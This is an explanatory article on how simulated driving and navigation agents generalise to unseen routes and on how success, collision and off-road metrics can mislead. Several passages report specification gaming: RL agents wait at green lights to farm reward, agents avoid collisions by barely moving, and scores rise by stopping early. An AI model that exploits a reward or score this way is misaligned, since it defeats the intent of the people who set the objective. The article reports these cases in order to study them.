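# How learned driving and navigation agents perform on unseen routes in simulation

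## What makes a route unseen?

A driving or navigation agent is a program that receives observations of its surroundings and chooses, many times a second, how to steer, accelerate or move. Its choices come from a policy, a learned function (usually a neural network) that maps observations to actions. Researchers train policies in two main ways. Imitation learning adjusts the policy to copy the recorded actions of a human or an expert program. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the reward that a scoring rule assigns to its actions.

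Learned driving and navigation agents train on routes, each made up of a start, a goal and the path between them on a given map. One attempt at a route is an episode, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of time. A seen route is one the agent trained on, and an unseen or held-out route is one that researchers kept back for testing. An unseen route may follow streets the agent has driven many times, or it may run through a city with different traffic rules.

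### Why the practice happens in simulators

Public roads are a poor place to learn driving by trial and error. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) lists five problems with training robots in the physical world: training runs no faster than real time, a badly trained robot can hurt someone, the equipment is expensive, rare situations are hard to stage, and other laboratories can't easily repeat the conditions. A simulator avoids most of these problems and allows far more practice. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), one RL agent completed 630 years' worth of driving in under two weeks on a single graphics processor.

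Five simulators matter most here. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) renders towns with traffic, pedestrians and weather in enough detail for an agent to drive by camera. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) runs fast because it isn't photorealistic, and it can assemble any number of maps from road blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. It succeeded PGDrive, the simulator from *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020). nuPlan tests everyday driving by replaying logs of real traffic. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) runs more than a million simulation steps per second on short scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. In Habitat, the one indoor simulator, a virtual robot finds its way through buildings.

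### One step of training

At each step, the RL agent that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained in CARLA receives its two latest camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, along with its speed, its distance to the goal, its collision damage and an instruction for the next junction. The policy turns these into three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator then advances a tenth of a second and returns a new observation and a reward.

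Then comes the update. A common family of algorithms is actor-critic, which Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain in a survey of about 100 papers. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate, V(s), of all the reward the agent can still expect from situation s. After a step from s to a new situation s′ that earned reward r, the algorithm computes the "advantage" of the action:

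A = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

The factor γ is at most 1, usually just below it, and makes later reward count for less. Suppose the critic predicted 40 points, and the agent then earns 1 point and reaches a situation where the critic predicts 41 more. With γ at 1, the advantage is 1 + 41 − 40 = 2. Because the step went better than predicted, the algorithm makes the policy more likely to choose that action in similar situations. A negative advantage makes it less likely. Training repeats this millions or billions of times, using only situations from the training routes.

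Many agents don't use a camera. Delavari and colleagues found agents that use lidar (distances measured by laser), bird's-eye images, or positions read directly from the simulator. In MetaDrive, the standard observation includes the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 240 directions, up to 50 metres.

The agent also needs directions, which can be given in several ways. In CARLA's original tests, a planner searched the road network with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and passed on only turn commands: left, right or straight on. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2021), whose agent learned by imitation, explains that a command is necessary because several actions are correct at a junction and the camera image alone doesn't show which one the route requires. Other agents follow waypoints, which are positions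 along the path, spaced about 50 metres apart in MetaDrive. The least detailed guidance is a goal point alone, as in GPUDrive or in Habitat's PointGoal task, where the robot gets target coordinates and no map.

An unseen route is harder for an agent given only a goal point than for one given closely spaced waypoints, because it must also work out the path. Waypoints divide a long new route into short segments, most of them similar to ones the agent has followed before.

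### What earns reward

A typical reward has a term for progress, a penalty for collision and a penalty for leaving the drivable area, which is the part of the map where the agent may move:

r(t) = w₁ · (d(t−1) − d(t)) − w₂ · C(t) − w₃ · O(t)

In this formula, d is the distance left to the goal, C is 1 if the agent collides at step t and 0 otherwise, O is 1 if the agent is off the road and 0 otherwise, and the three weights set how much each term counts relative to the others.

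The rewards used in practice differ in their terms and weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave one point per metre of progress, added a little for gains in speed, and subtracted points for collision damage and for overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane. The overlap terms apply to the change since the previous step, so a car that mounts the sidewalk loses up to two points and gets them back when it drives off. MetaDrive gives +10 on arrival and −5 for a crash or for leaving the road, plus small rewards for progress and speed. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward of the three: 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 for each time off the road. Episodes continue after a crash, so an agent that hits one car and still arrives receives a net reward of 0.25.

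Summing separate reward terms can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that RL agents trained on one popular summed reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The agents received reward for every step they stood still at a red light, so they gained by missing the green. The alternative reward in *CaRL* starts from the share of the route completed in each step and multiplies it by factors below 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode. Because the total reward is limited to what one completed route provides, agents can't collect more by waiting for another red light.

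### From new traffic to a new city

In an imaginary town, three streets (A, B and C) run east to west and three avenues (1, 2 and 3) cross them, forming nine junctions connected by twelve stretches of road.

```
A1 --- A2 --- A3
 |      |      |
B1 --- B2 --- B3
 |      |      |
C1 --- C2 --- C3
```

An agent trains on three routes here: A1 to B3 through A2 and B2, A2 to C3 through B2 and C2, and B1 to B3 straight along B Street. Together they cover six of the twelve stretches.

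The mildest change is to keep the route but change the traffic. The agent drives from A1 to B3 again, but this time a pedestrian steps out at A2. In CARLA, a random seed determines where other cars and pedestrians appear. The route still counts as seen, but new traffic alone can change the scores. Sisask and colleagues ran every CARLA test route three times because the outcome varied with the seed. New weather is the same kind of change, and the original CARLA benchmark reports it separately from a new town.

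The agent now drives from A1 to C3 through A2, B2 and C2. This route is unseen because the agent never trained on this start-and-goal pair. But it has driven every stretch in the same direction and crossed every junction the same way. It turned right at A2 on its first training route, and went straight over B2 and left at C2 on its second. The route from B1 to C3 is slightly newer, because the agent has driven all its stretches but has never turned right at B2. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this ability to recombine known parts "systematicity" in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

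An "unseen pair" of start and goal is often less demanding than it sounds. Nine junctions make 72 ordered pairs, and the agent trained on three of them. Of the remaining 69, 14 need no new road, and ten of those 14 are part of a training route, such as A2 to B3.

Researchers can also lose their unseen pairs by accident. In *Integrating Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-based Path Planners for Automated Driving* (2020), each episode starts with a random origin and destination, and A* finds the path. On a map as small as this grid, long training of that kind would cover all 72 pairs, so a held-out pair would exist only if someone had set it aside beforehand. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did test on starts and goals that differ from the ones in training, but they labeled the results "training conditions", which obscures this.

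A route from A3 to C3, down the third avenue, is less familiar because the agent has driven neither stretch of it. The lane markings, traffic lights and style of building are still the ones it trained with. Tests on recorded scenes probably involve about this much novelty. For example, Cornelisse and colleagues trained on one set of nine-second Waymo scenes and tested on 10,000 others from the same dataset.

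The next kind of unseen route is in a different town, with its own street plan. CARLA began with two towns, Town 1 for training (2.9 km of road) and Town 2 for testing (1.4 km), which differ in layout, surface textures and 3D models. The change between training and test towns can be much larger. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports on RL agents that trained in Town 2 and then drove in four others, including Town 4, a large highway layout, and Town 5, which has roads on several levels. The change is smaller in MetaDrive, where the held-out maps are new but built from the same set of blocks as the training maps. What the agent observes also matters, since unfamiliar house fronts can't affect an agent that gets its lane positions directly from the simulator.

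A new city may have different road geometry and rules. Sisask and colleagues trained RL agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them on CARLA routes. Their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and their training reward had no penalty for driving over a stop line, which CARLA penalises. The look of the traffic lights can also matter. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), an RL agent trained in a single town with American lights did very poorly in an unseen town with European ones.

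The last kind of novelty is an object or event that never appeared in training, such as a broken-down lorry across B Street. It can occur even on a seen route. It belongs at the far end of the scale because the agent may have no familiar parts to recombine. Whether an event is new depends on the training set, not on how dangerous it looks. The CARLA benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues used stages between 5 and 21 dangerous situations on each route, all drawn from seven types. For an agent that has practised all seven, these situations are closer to new traffic than to this kind of novelty.

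The order is rough. A new pair that crosses an awkward junction could well be harder than a tidy new town.

### The generalisation gap

The tests above are normally zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training in the new setting. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with transfer learning and meta-learning, which allow the agent several practice episodes there first. To express how much an agent loses on unseen routes, take any measure M and subtract:

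gap(M) = (mean of M on seen routes) − (mean of M on unseen routes)

M can be the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal under the benchmark's rules. It can also be the share of episodes with a collision or the share in which the agent leaves the drivable area, though benchmarks count these failures differently. A positive gap means the agent does worse on unseen routes if M is the success rate, and better if M is a failure rate. Kirk and colleagues write the formula for a loss, which training tries to minimize, and subtract in the opposite order.

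Cornelisse and colleagues trained their agents by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. For each type of failure, they report the average percentage of agents per scene over 10,000 training scenes and 10,000 held-out ones, so the gap between the two sets can be calculated.

| Measure | Seen | Unseen | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84 | 99.81 | +0.03 |
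| Collided | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Went off the road | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| None of these | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.01 |

The success rate hardly changes, while collisions rise by about a sixth and off-road events by about a fifth. But results vary enough between scenes that differences this small could be due to chance.

The gap between training and test performance can also be misleading. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model performing at random has a gap of zero, and that the test set may be easier or harder than the training set. In Li and colleagues' experiments, RL agents trained on more than 100 recorded Waymo cases did slightly better on the test cases than on the training cases, probably because people had hand-picked the test cases while the training set still contained faulty ones.

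In the 2017 CARLA results, the drop in success rate between towns is a poor measure of how well an agent handles unseen routes. When driving to an arbitrary destination through empty streets, the reinforcement learning (RL) agent succeeded 14% of the time in Town 1 and 3% in Town 2, which was new to it. The imitation agent's success rate fell from 86% to 40%. Judged only by the drop, 11 points against 46, the RL agent generalised about four times as well, but it failed 97% of the time in Town 2. The Town 1 figures already come from new start-and-goal pairs, so neither drop compares seen routes with unseen ones. The Town 2 routes were also shorter, averaging 360 metres against 770 in Town 1.

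## How are collisions and leaving the road measured, and what does success rate hide?

In the 2017 CARLA tests, an agent could hit a parked car, drive along the sidewalk and still succeed. According to Huang's *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation* (2021), infractions in those tests were recorded but didn't end the episode. The agent only had to reach the goal within the time the best path would take at 10 km/h. In NoCrash, a later CARLA benchmark, a collision above a set magnitude ends the episode as a failure, so success rates are comparable only between tests that define success the same way.

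### What counts as each outcome

The four possible outcomes of an episode are success, collision, leaving the drivable area, and reaching the time limit (a timeout). The out-of-bound rate, which many papers call the "off-road rate" or "out-of-road rate", is the share of episodes in which the agent leaves the drivable area. Some papers use "collision rate" to mean collisions per kilometre.

Benchmarks differ on what counts as reaching the goal. Emerge Lab's *Simulator Guide* lists two measures for PufferDrive, a simulator from the lab that built GPUDrive. The completion rate is the share of agents that reach the goal, and the "score" is the share that reach it without colliding or leaving the road.

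Benchmarks also differ on which collisions count. PufferDrive counts only contact with other road users. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, counts only collisions that are the agent's fault. These are collisions where the car hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or is in a side collision while in a junction or across several lanes. Being hit from behind by another driver doesn't lower the score. One collision with a static object such as a traffic cone halves this part of the score, and anything worse reduces it to zero.

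Episodes usually time out after a fixed number of steps, but some researchers also stop an agent that is stuck. *DriveVLM-RL* counts an agent as stuck after more than 90 seconds below 1 km/h. MetaDrive flags a timeout as "truncated" and a crash or arrival as "terminated" (*Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*). The distinction matters in training because no reward can follow a crash that ends the episode, so the critic's estimate of future reward, V(s′), drops out of the advantage formula. After a timeout, the estimate should stay in because the car could have driven on.

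### Where the drivable area ends

The simulators disagree most about leaving the road. In the table, "Leaderboard" is CARLA's public benchmark, which runs submitted agents on hidden routes.

| Setting | The agent has left the road when | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | it drives off-road | that share of the route earns no score |
| CARLA, as used in *DriveVLM-RL* | it is over 3 m from the lane centre | the episode ends |
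| MetaDrive, generated maps | it drives out of the road | the episode ends by default |
| MetaDrive, recorded scenes | it is over 4 m from the recorded path | the episode ends |
| NAVSIM | any corner of the car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas | the plan fails the check |
| PufferDrive | the car crosses a road edge | a small penalty, and the episode continues |

The same drive can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, on a single lane 3.5 metres wide with nothing drivable on either side, NAVSIM's rule flags a car 1.84 metres wide once it is 0.83 metres off centre, because one side then crosses the lane edge. Under the 3-metre rule, the same car can be entirely outside the lane and still count as on the road. The 4-metre rule for recorded scenes can err the other way, by counting a car as "out of road" when it is on clear asphalt two lanes over from the path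 a human drove.

A strict boundary check can also catch errors that barely change the training loss. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained a planner by imitation and saw it occasionally place points slightly outside the road. Their imitation loss measured distance from the expert's path, so it hardly changed when a point crossed the boundary. They added a penalty for points outside the drivable area or close to its edge. NAVSIM isn't a full closed-loop test, because the planner commits to a path for the next four seconds and the recorded traffic doesn't react to it.

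Errors in the map can make a perfect success rate impossible. In GPUDrive, Kazemkhani and colleagues found scenes with mislabelled road edges, where the goal lay beyond an edge the car wasn't allowed to cross. They estimated that these errors capped the success rate at about 98%, so an agent that scores 97% there may be close to the limit.

### The stopping rule

If an episode ends at the first event, and each episode gets exactly one label, then the four rates sum to 1:

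success + collision + out-of-bound + timeout = 1

If an episode continues after an agent collides or leaves the road, that agent can still reach its goal and be counted in more than one rate. In the self-play results from Cornelisse and colleagues, the four percentages for held-out scenes add up to 100.70%, so most of the agents that collided or left the road must also have reached their goals. Between 0.44% of agents (the collision rate alone) and 0.75% (the collision and off-road rates added together) collided, left the road or did both. Another 0.14% neither failed nor arrived, so between 99.1% and 99.4% reached their goals without colliding or leaving the road.

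The stopping rule also affects which failure is recorded. If a car misses a bend, crosses the kerb and hits a wall two seconds later, a test that ends when the car leaves the road will not record the collision.

- In MetaDrive's default setting, the episode ends at the kerb. The record shows an out-of-road failure, and the car never reaches the wall.
- In NoCrash, the episode runs on until the wall. If the impact is hard enough, the record shows a collision.
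- On the CARLA Leaderboard, the record shows both the stretch of off-road driving and a collision with a static object.
- In PufferDrive, the car has crossed a road edge, but a wall isn't a road user, so only the off-road rate goes up.

If the wall stands right at the kerb, a car can leave the road and hit the wall in the same step. MetaDrive's reward and cost code checks for leaving the road first, so it applies only that penalty, but the step's information still includes a separate flag for each event. Counting failures from the flags may therefore give more collisions than counting them from the penalties. In SafeMetaDriveEnv, a variant for safety research, episodes continue after crashes with vehicles or objects, so its crash counts aren't comparable with those from the default setting.

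When an episode ends at the first event, an early failure prevents later ones, so fixing one kind of failure can raise the rate of another. Suppose an agent leaves the road at an early bend in 30 of 100 episodes. Of the 70 episodes that get past the bend, 14 end in a collision in heavier traffic further on. If engineers fix the agent's cornering, all 100 episodes reach the traffic, and at the same one-in-five chance, 20 end in a collision. The collision rate rises from 14% to 20%, although the agent handles traffic as well as before.

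### Equal success, different failures

Here is another invented example. Two agents each drive 100 unseen routes, and every episode ends at the first event.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 80 | 80 |
| Collision | 16 | 3 |
| Left the drivable area | 2 | 15 |
| Timeout | 2 | 2 |

The two agents have the same success rate but need different improvements. Agent A mostly fails by colliding. If all 16 of its collisions were with other traffic, it might succeed on up to 96 of the same routes without traffic. Agent B would reach 83 at most, because it mostly fails at following the road. Agent A would probably benefit from more practice in traffic, and agent B from more varied bends and junctions. The mix of failures can also change between seen and unseen routes while the success rate stays the same.

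It isn't obvious which agent is safer, because the four rates don't show how severe a failure was. Leaving the road could mean brushing a kerb on an empty street or driving through a bus stop.

### Longer routes lower the success rate

An agent has more chances to fail on a long route than on a short one. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ times per kilometre, wherever it is and however far it has already driven. Divide a route of L kilometres into n short pieces. The chance of failing on any one piece is about λL/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λL/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

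success = exp(−λL)

With 0.05 failures per kilometre, the agent succeeds on 95% of 1-kilometre routes and 61% of 10-kilometre routes. Nothing about its driving has changed.

The formula can also be rearranged to give failures per kilometre: λ = −ln(success) / L. For the imitation agent in the 2017 CARLA results, 86% success on Town 1's 770-metre routes gives about 0.2 failures per kilometre, and 40% on Town 2's 360-metre routes gives about 2.5. The success rate roughly halved, but failures per kilometre rose about thirteenfold. If the Town 2 routes had also been 770 metres long, the formula predicts a success rate of about 14%.

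These figures are rough because route lengths vary around the average and failures aren't spread evenly along a road. Ten kilometres of empty motorway may be easier than one kilometre with a dozen junctions, so failures per junction can be the better measure in a city. But a comparison of seen and unseen routes should at least match route lengths or report failures per kilometre.

The official routes on the CARLA Leaderboard run for 7 to 10 kilometres and contain many staged hazards. Few agents finish such long routes without a fault, so most would have a success rate close to zero. The Leaderboard instead uses a score that gives partial credit.

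### The driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula for a single route:

driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route the agent completed. P is the infraction penalty, where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. A perfect drive scores 100, and the overall result is the average score over all routes.

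In the previous version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor, so three collisions with vehicles gave 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60. The table shows an agent's score under each version if it finishes the route with one or three infractions of a single type.

| Infraction | 2.0 factor | 2.1 coefficient | Score after one (2.0 / 2.1) | Score after three (2.0 / 2.1) |
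|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 / 50 | 13 / 25 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 / 59 | 22 / 32 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 / 63 | 27 / 36 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 / 71 | 34 / 45 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 / 80 | 51 / 57 |

The current version also applies a penalty coefficient of 0.40 when an agent fails to yield to an emergency vehicle or takes more than four minutes to get through a staged situation. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic carries a penalty of up to 0.40 at each quarter of the route. Some events end the route, such as straying more than 30 metres from it or taking no action for 180 seconds.

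A single infraction lowers the score by about the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions lower it much less in the new version. CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had found that they could score higher by giving up early. Suppose an agent hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route. Under the old rules, it would score 7.2 if it stopped after two tenths and 0.6 if it finished. Under the new rules, it would score 8.3 if it stopped at the same point and 12.5 if it finished. When infractions come at a steady rate, driving on now always raises the score.

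Stopping early can still raise the score if the agent would have collisions later in the route. An agent that drives the first half without infractions but would hit two vehicles in the second half scores 50 if it stops halfway and 42 if it finishes. CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions, so a paper that reports a driving score needs to name the version.

A driving score can't show which kind of failure occurred. An agent that finishes the route but hits one car scores 100 / 1.7, or 58.8, the same as an agent that drives without a fault but stops after 58.8% of the route.

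Leaving the road lowers the Leaderboard score surprisingly little. The Leaderboard subtracts the off-road share of the route from the penalty factor, which cancels the credit for covering that distance. An agent that drives 5% of a route on the grass, hits nothing and finishes scores about 95, while one that runs a single stop sign scores 80. If agents A and B above drove on the Leaderboard, B would probably lose fewer points for its failures than A, provided that B got back to the road.

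Huang found a case in which an agent scored higher than another by driving in the wrong lane. On one Leaderboard route, agent A turned into the correct lane of a highway, but later drifted into an exit and left the route, which ended its run. Agent B turned into the wrong lane, never came near the exit and finished. Nobody knows how B would have handled the exit from the correct lane. Huang suggested putting an agent back on the route after such an error and counting the resets, or replacing long routes with short pass-or-fail situations.

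### When stopping is the right answer

Sometimes the road ahead is blocked and the agent should stop. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) describes tests in which the correct action changes from "go" to "stop" as one measurement changes. In the main example, two cars are parked on opposite sides of a road in CARLA, and the gap between them shrinks over twelve steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The agent's car is 1.84 metres wide, and gaps below 2.30 metres count as blocked, which allows for mirrors and a safety margin. Each agent attempts each width three times, with different traffic.

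Bulat and colleagues used these runs to draw two curves for each agent. "Commitment" is the probability that the agent tries to pass, and "competence" is the probability that it passes without contact. Each curve's failure boundary is the width at which it crosses one half. If an agent has good judgement, the two boundaries are close together, because it stops trying at about the width where it stops succeeding.

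TFv6 and BridgeDrive both learned by imitating a rule-based expert program, but they behaved differently. TFv6's commitment boundary was at 2.82 metres and its competence boundary at 2.84. It stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was blocked, but it also did not try to pass in 8 of the 24 runs where it could have. BridgeDrive tried to pass at every width, even when the road was fully closed. It passed cleanly only at widths of 2.90 metres or more, and in one case it pushed a parked car 55 metres.

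In one matched pair of runs on the closed road, TFv6 stopped and received a driving score of 39.1, while BridgeDrive drove through and received 54.5. BridgeDrive scored higher because completing the rest of the route added more to its score than the collision penalty took away.

This doesn't always happen. Averaged over all the blocked widths, BridgeDrive scored 36.1, slightly below TFv6's 39.1. SimLingo, another agent trained by imitation, is a clearer case. It never stopped at a blocked gap but had the highest average, 52.2, while the agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

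Bulat and colleagues propose a different summary, which they call decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs that the agent passes cleanly + share of blocked runs in which it stops)

An agent that always stops scores 0.5 on this measure, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. TFv6 averaged 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26 over the parked-car test and two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic, where the agent sometimes has to wait for a gap. Their average driving scores on the same tests were close, at 75.5 and 71.8. Even TFv6 waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where the gaps were too short, so an agent that stops for parked cars may still turn in front of moving ones.

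Decision accuracy depends on where its designers set the thresholds between passable and blocked. When Bulat and colleagues moved those thresholds, the agents in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the top two and bottom two didn't. Decision accuracy also counts every clean pass equally. In a separate test with street barriers, three of the agents made 42 clean passes, and in 15 of them the gap to a barrier was less than 13 centimetres, the allowance for a wing mirror. Those runs still received driving scores between 86 and 97.

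### Contact inside successful episodes

Indoor navigation has had a similar problem, much of it hidden by a simulator setting. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for robots that follow written directions through a building, such as going downstairs and stopping by a table. It tested six published agents in Habitat on 1,839 episodes from the standard unseen validation set. An episode succeeds if the agent decides to stop within 3 metres of the goal, and fails if it has not done so within 500 actions. The paper groups the agents by architecture, not by training method. Agents for this task learn mainly by imitation, so the results are weak evidence about RL in particular.

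Habitat keeps a map of the floor area where the robot's body fits. If a forward step would end outside that area, the simulator either slides the robot along the wall or furniture, which is the usual setting, or blocks it, leaving it where it is. With either setting, Pham and colleagues count a contact whenever the simulator shortens the agent's step. They call a success with at least one contact a "dirty success".

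| Agent | Success with sliding (%) | Success with blocking (%) | Change (points) | Successes with contact, sliding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | −36.1 | 56.8 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | −14.1 | 41.7 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | −15.4 | 40.2 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | −28.3 | 38.5 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | −18.1 | 40.9 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | −11.7 | 41.5 |

When agents could slide along obstacles, between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful episodes involved contact. OmniNav had the highest success rate and also the largest share of successes with contact. About 29% of all its episodes were both successful and free of contact, compared with 38% for ETP-R1.

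With the same agents and episodes, blocking lowered success by 11.7 to 36.1 points compared with sliding, and OmniNav fell from first place to third. Depending on the agent, blocking turned 44% to 91% of the successes that involved contact under sliding into failures, compared with 11% to 42% of the successes without contact. The main cause was that agents got stuck. The share of episodes in which an agent pushed against an obstacle at least five times in a row rose from about 5% to between 43% and 71%, because sliding had been steering agents around obstacles they couldn't get past by themselves. Of the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed, only three stated which setting they used.

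In a typical dirty success, the first contact came between 32% and 46% of the way through the episode, well before arrival. ETP-R1's dirty successes averaged five contact steps each. On RxR-CE, a second benchmark with longer routes, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes involved contact, and blocking cut its success rate by 39.5 points. Longer routes offer more chances for contact, but RxR-CE also uses a different robot body and camera.

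Measured collision rates also depend on how contact is detected. Some programs infer a collision when the robot tries to move forward and doesn't move. With sliding enabled, the robot usually keeps moving after it touches a wall, so this method missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes where it occurred. For ETP-R1, it would have put the share of dirty successes at 6.4% instead of 41.7%.

Pham and colleagues also built a guard that overrides forward steps likely to end in contact. With sliding on, the guard removed 58% to 88% of contact steps in the four agents they tested, but success rates changed by less than one point. The drop in contact would not be visible from success rates alone. With blocking, the guard raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points in five agents.

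A contact here is counted whenever a step is shortened, regardless of force or damage, so it could be a light brush against a door frame. The simulated buildings also contain no moving people, so the results provide little evidence about whether these robots would be safe around people.

### Few collisions because the agent barely moves

A low collision rate can be just as misleading, because an agent can avoid collisions by standing still. *DriveVLM-RL* compares twelve RL agents trained in CARLA's Town 2. They have the same observations and network design, and differ mainly in their rewards. An episode ends when the agent collides, gets stuck, leaves the road or has driven 3 kilometres. After training, the agents drove ten Town 2 routes that they hadn't seen before. The table shows results for seven of the agents, averaged over three training runs.

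| RL agent | Training episodes with a collision (%) | Distance per training episode (m) | Success on unseen routes (%) | Collisions per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 2.4 | 53 | 0 | 0.07 |
| LORD | 6.3 | 111 | 0 | 0.07 |
| VLM-RM | 6.7 | 62 | 0 | 0.00 |
| TIRL-SAC | 8.3 | 14 | 0 | 0.07 |
| RoboCLIP | 9.7 | 130 | 0 | 0.03 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 19.0 | 1,347 | 57 | 0.20 |
| Revolve-auto | 93.0 | 1,284 | 40 | 0.60 |

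The five agents with the lowest collision rates in training never completed a test route. They travelled between 1.5 and 4.1 metres on average before their test episodes ended. VLM-RM had no collisions, and its average speed was 0.08 km/h.

TIRL-SAC behaves this way because its reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so an agent that never moves gets the highest possible total. The other four agents were rewarded for how well the scene matched a written description, which evidently gave them too little reason to drive.

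Collisions per kilometre takes distance into account, but the figure depends on how episodes are averaged. The paper reports 131 collisions per kilometre for TIRL-SAC, but dividing its average collision rate by its average distance gives about 6. The published figure is probably an average of each episode's ratio, in which a crash after one metre counts as 1,000 collisions per kilometre. Dividing total collisions by total kilometres avoids this.

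Success rate and collision rate don't measure how hard an agent hits something. On the test routes, the VLM-RL agent had half as many collisions as DriveVLM-RL, 0.10 per episode against 0.20, but its average collision speed was higher, 10.1 km/h against 1.75 km/h. With ten routes and three training runs per agent, both average speeds come from only a few crashes.

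## How do agents perform on new start-and-goal pairs in a place they know?

Few researchers have scored an agent on both the start-and-goal pairs it trained on and held-out pairs from the same map, although the generalisation gap should be easy to measure when only the start or the goal is new. The best-known driving benchmark includes only new pairs, and the clearest comparisons come from agents in environments with no other cars.

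### The first CARLA benchmark

In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built three drivers for Town 1. One learned by RL, one learned by imitation, and the third was a conventional pipeline in which a network labels the parts of the camera image, hand-written rules choose waypoints and a controller steers towards them. The RL agent used A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which several copies of an agent (here ten) drive at the same time and update one shared policy. It trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving, and each training episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit something or ran out of time. The imitation agent learned from 14 hours of recordings.

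All three drivers attempted four tasks:

- **Straight:** the goal is straight ahead on an empty street.
- **One turn:** the goal is one turn away, again on empty streets.
- **Navigation:** the goal can be anywhere in town, and the streets are still empty.
- **Navigation with traffic:** the same task with cars and pedestrians.

The table shows success rates in weather that the agents had trained in. Every Town 1 route had a start and goal that the agents hadn't trained on.

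| Task | Average route, Town 1 / Town 2 (m) | RL, Town 1 (%) | RL, Town 2 (%) | Imitation, Town 1 (%) | Imitation, Town 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 200 / 100 | 89 | 74 | 95 | 97 |
| One turn | 400 / 170 | 34 | 12 | 89 | 59 |
| Navigation | 770 / 360 | 14 | 3 | 86 | 40 |
| Navigation with traffic | 770 / 360 | 7 | 2 | 83 | 38 |

The conventional pipeline did almost as well as the imitation agent in Town 1 traffic (77%) and worse in Town 2 traffic (24%).

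In Town 1, the RL agent could usually follow a new straight road, but it failed two times out of three on routes with a single turn. Longer routes don't explain this, because its failures per kilometre also rose, from about 0.6 on straight routes to 2.7 on routes with one turn and 2.6 on free navigation. The imitation agent's rate stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 on all three. The planner told both agents which way to turn, so the RL agent only had to get the car round the corner, not find the way.

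The agent may have had the same trouble on its training routes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published no score for those routes, and an agent that never learned to turn would produce the same figures, so nobody can tell how much of the 86% failure rate on free navigation comes from the new start-and-goal pairs.

The RL agent was also sensitive to weather. In Town 1, in weather it hadn't trained in (clouds, or soft rain at sunset), its success rate fell from 34% to 16% on routes with one turn and from 14% to 2% on free navigation, about as low as in the new town. The imitation agent's scores on the same tasks hardly changed (89% to 90%, and 86% to 84%). Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that they trained only the imitation agent on randomly altered images.

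### Why even these scores were generous

Collisions didn't end a test episode or make it count as a failure, and the time limit for a 770-metre route was more than four and a half minutes. The infraction counts for navigation with traffic show how lenient these rules were.

| Average distance between infractions (km) | RL, Town 1 | RL, Town 2 | Imitation, Town 1 | Imitation, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
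| Driving in the opposite lane | 0.18 | 0.23 | 33.4 | 1.12 |
| Driving on the sidewalk | 0.75 | 0.43 | 12.9 | 0.76 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.42 | 0.23 | 5.38 | 0.40 |
| Hitting a car | 0.58 | 0.41 | 3.26 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 17.8 | 2.55 | 6.35 | 1.88 |

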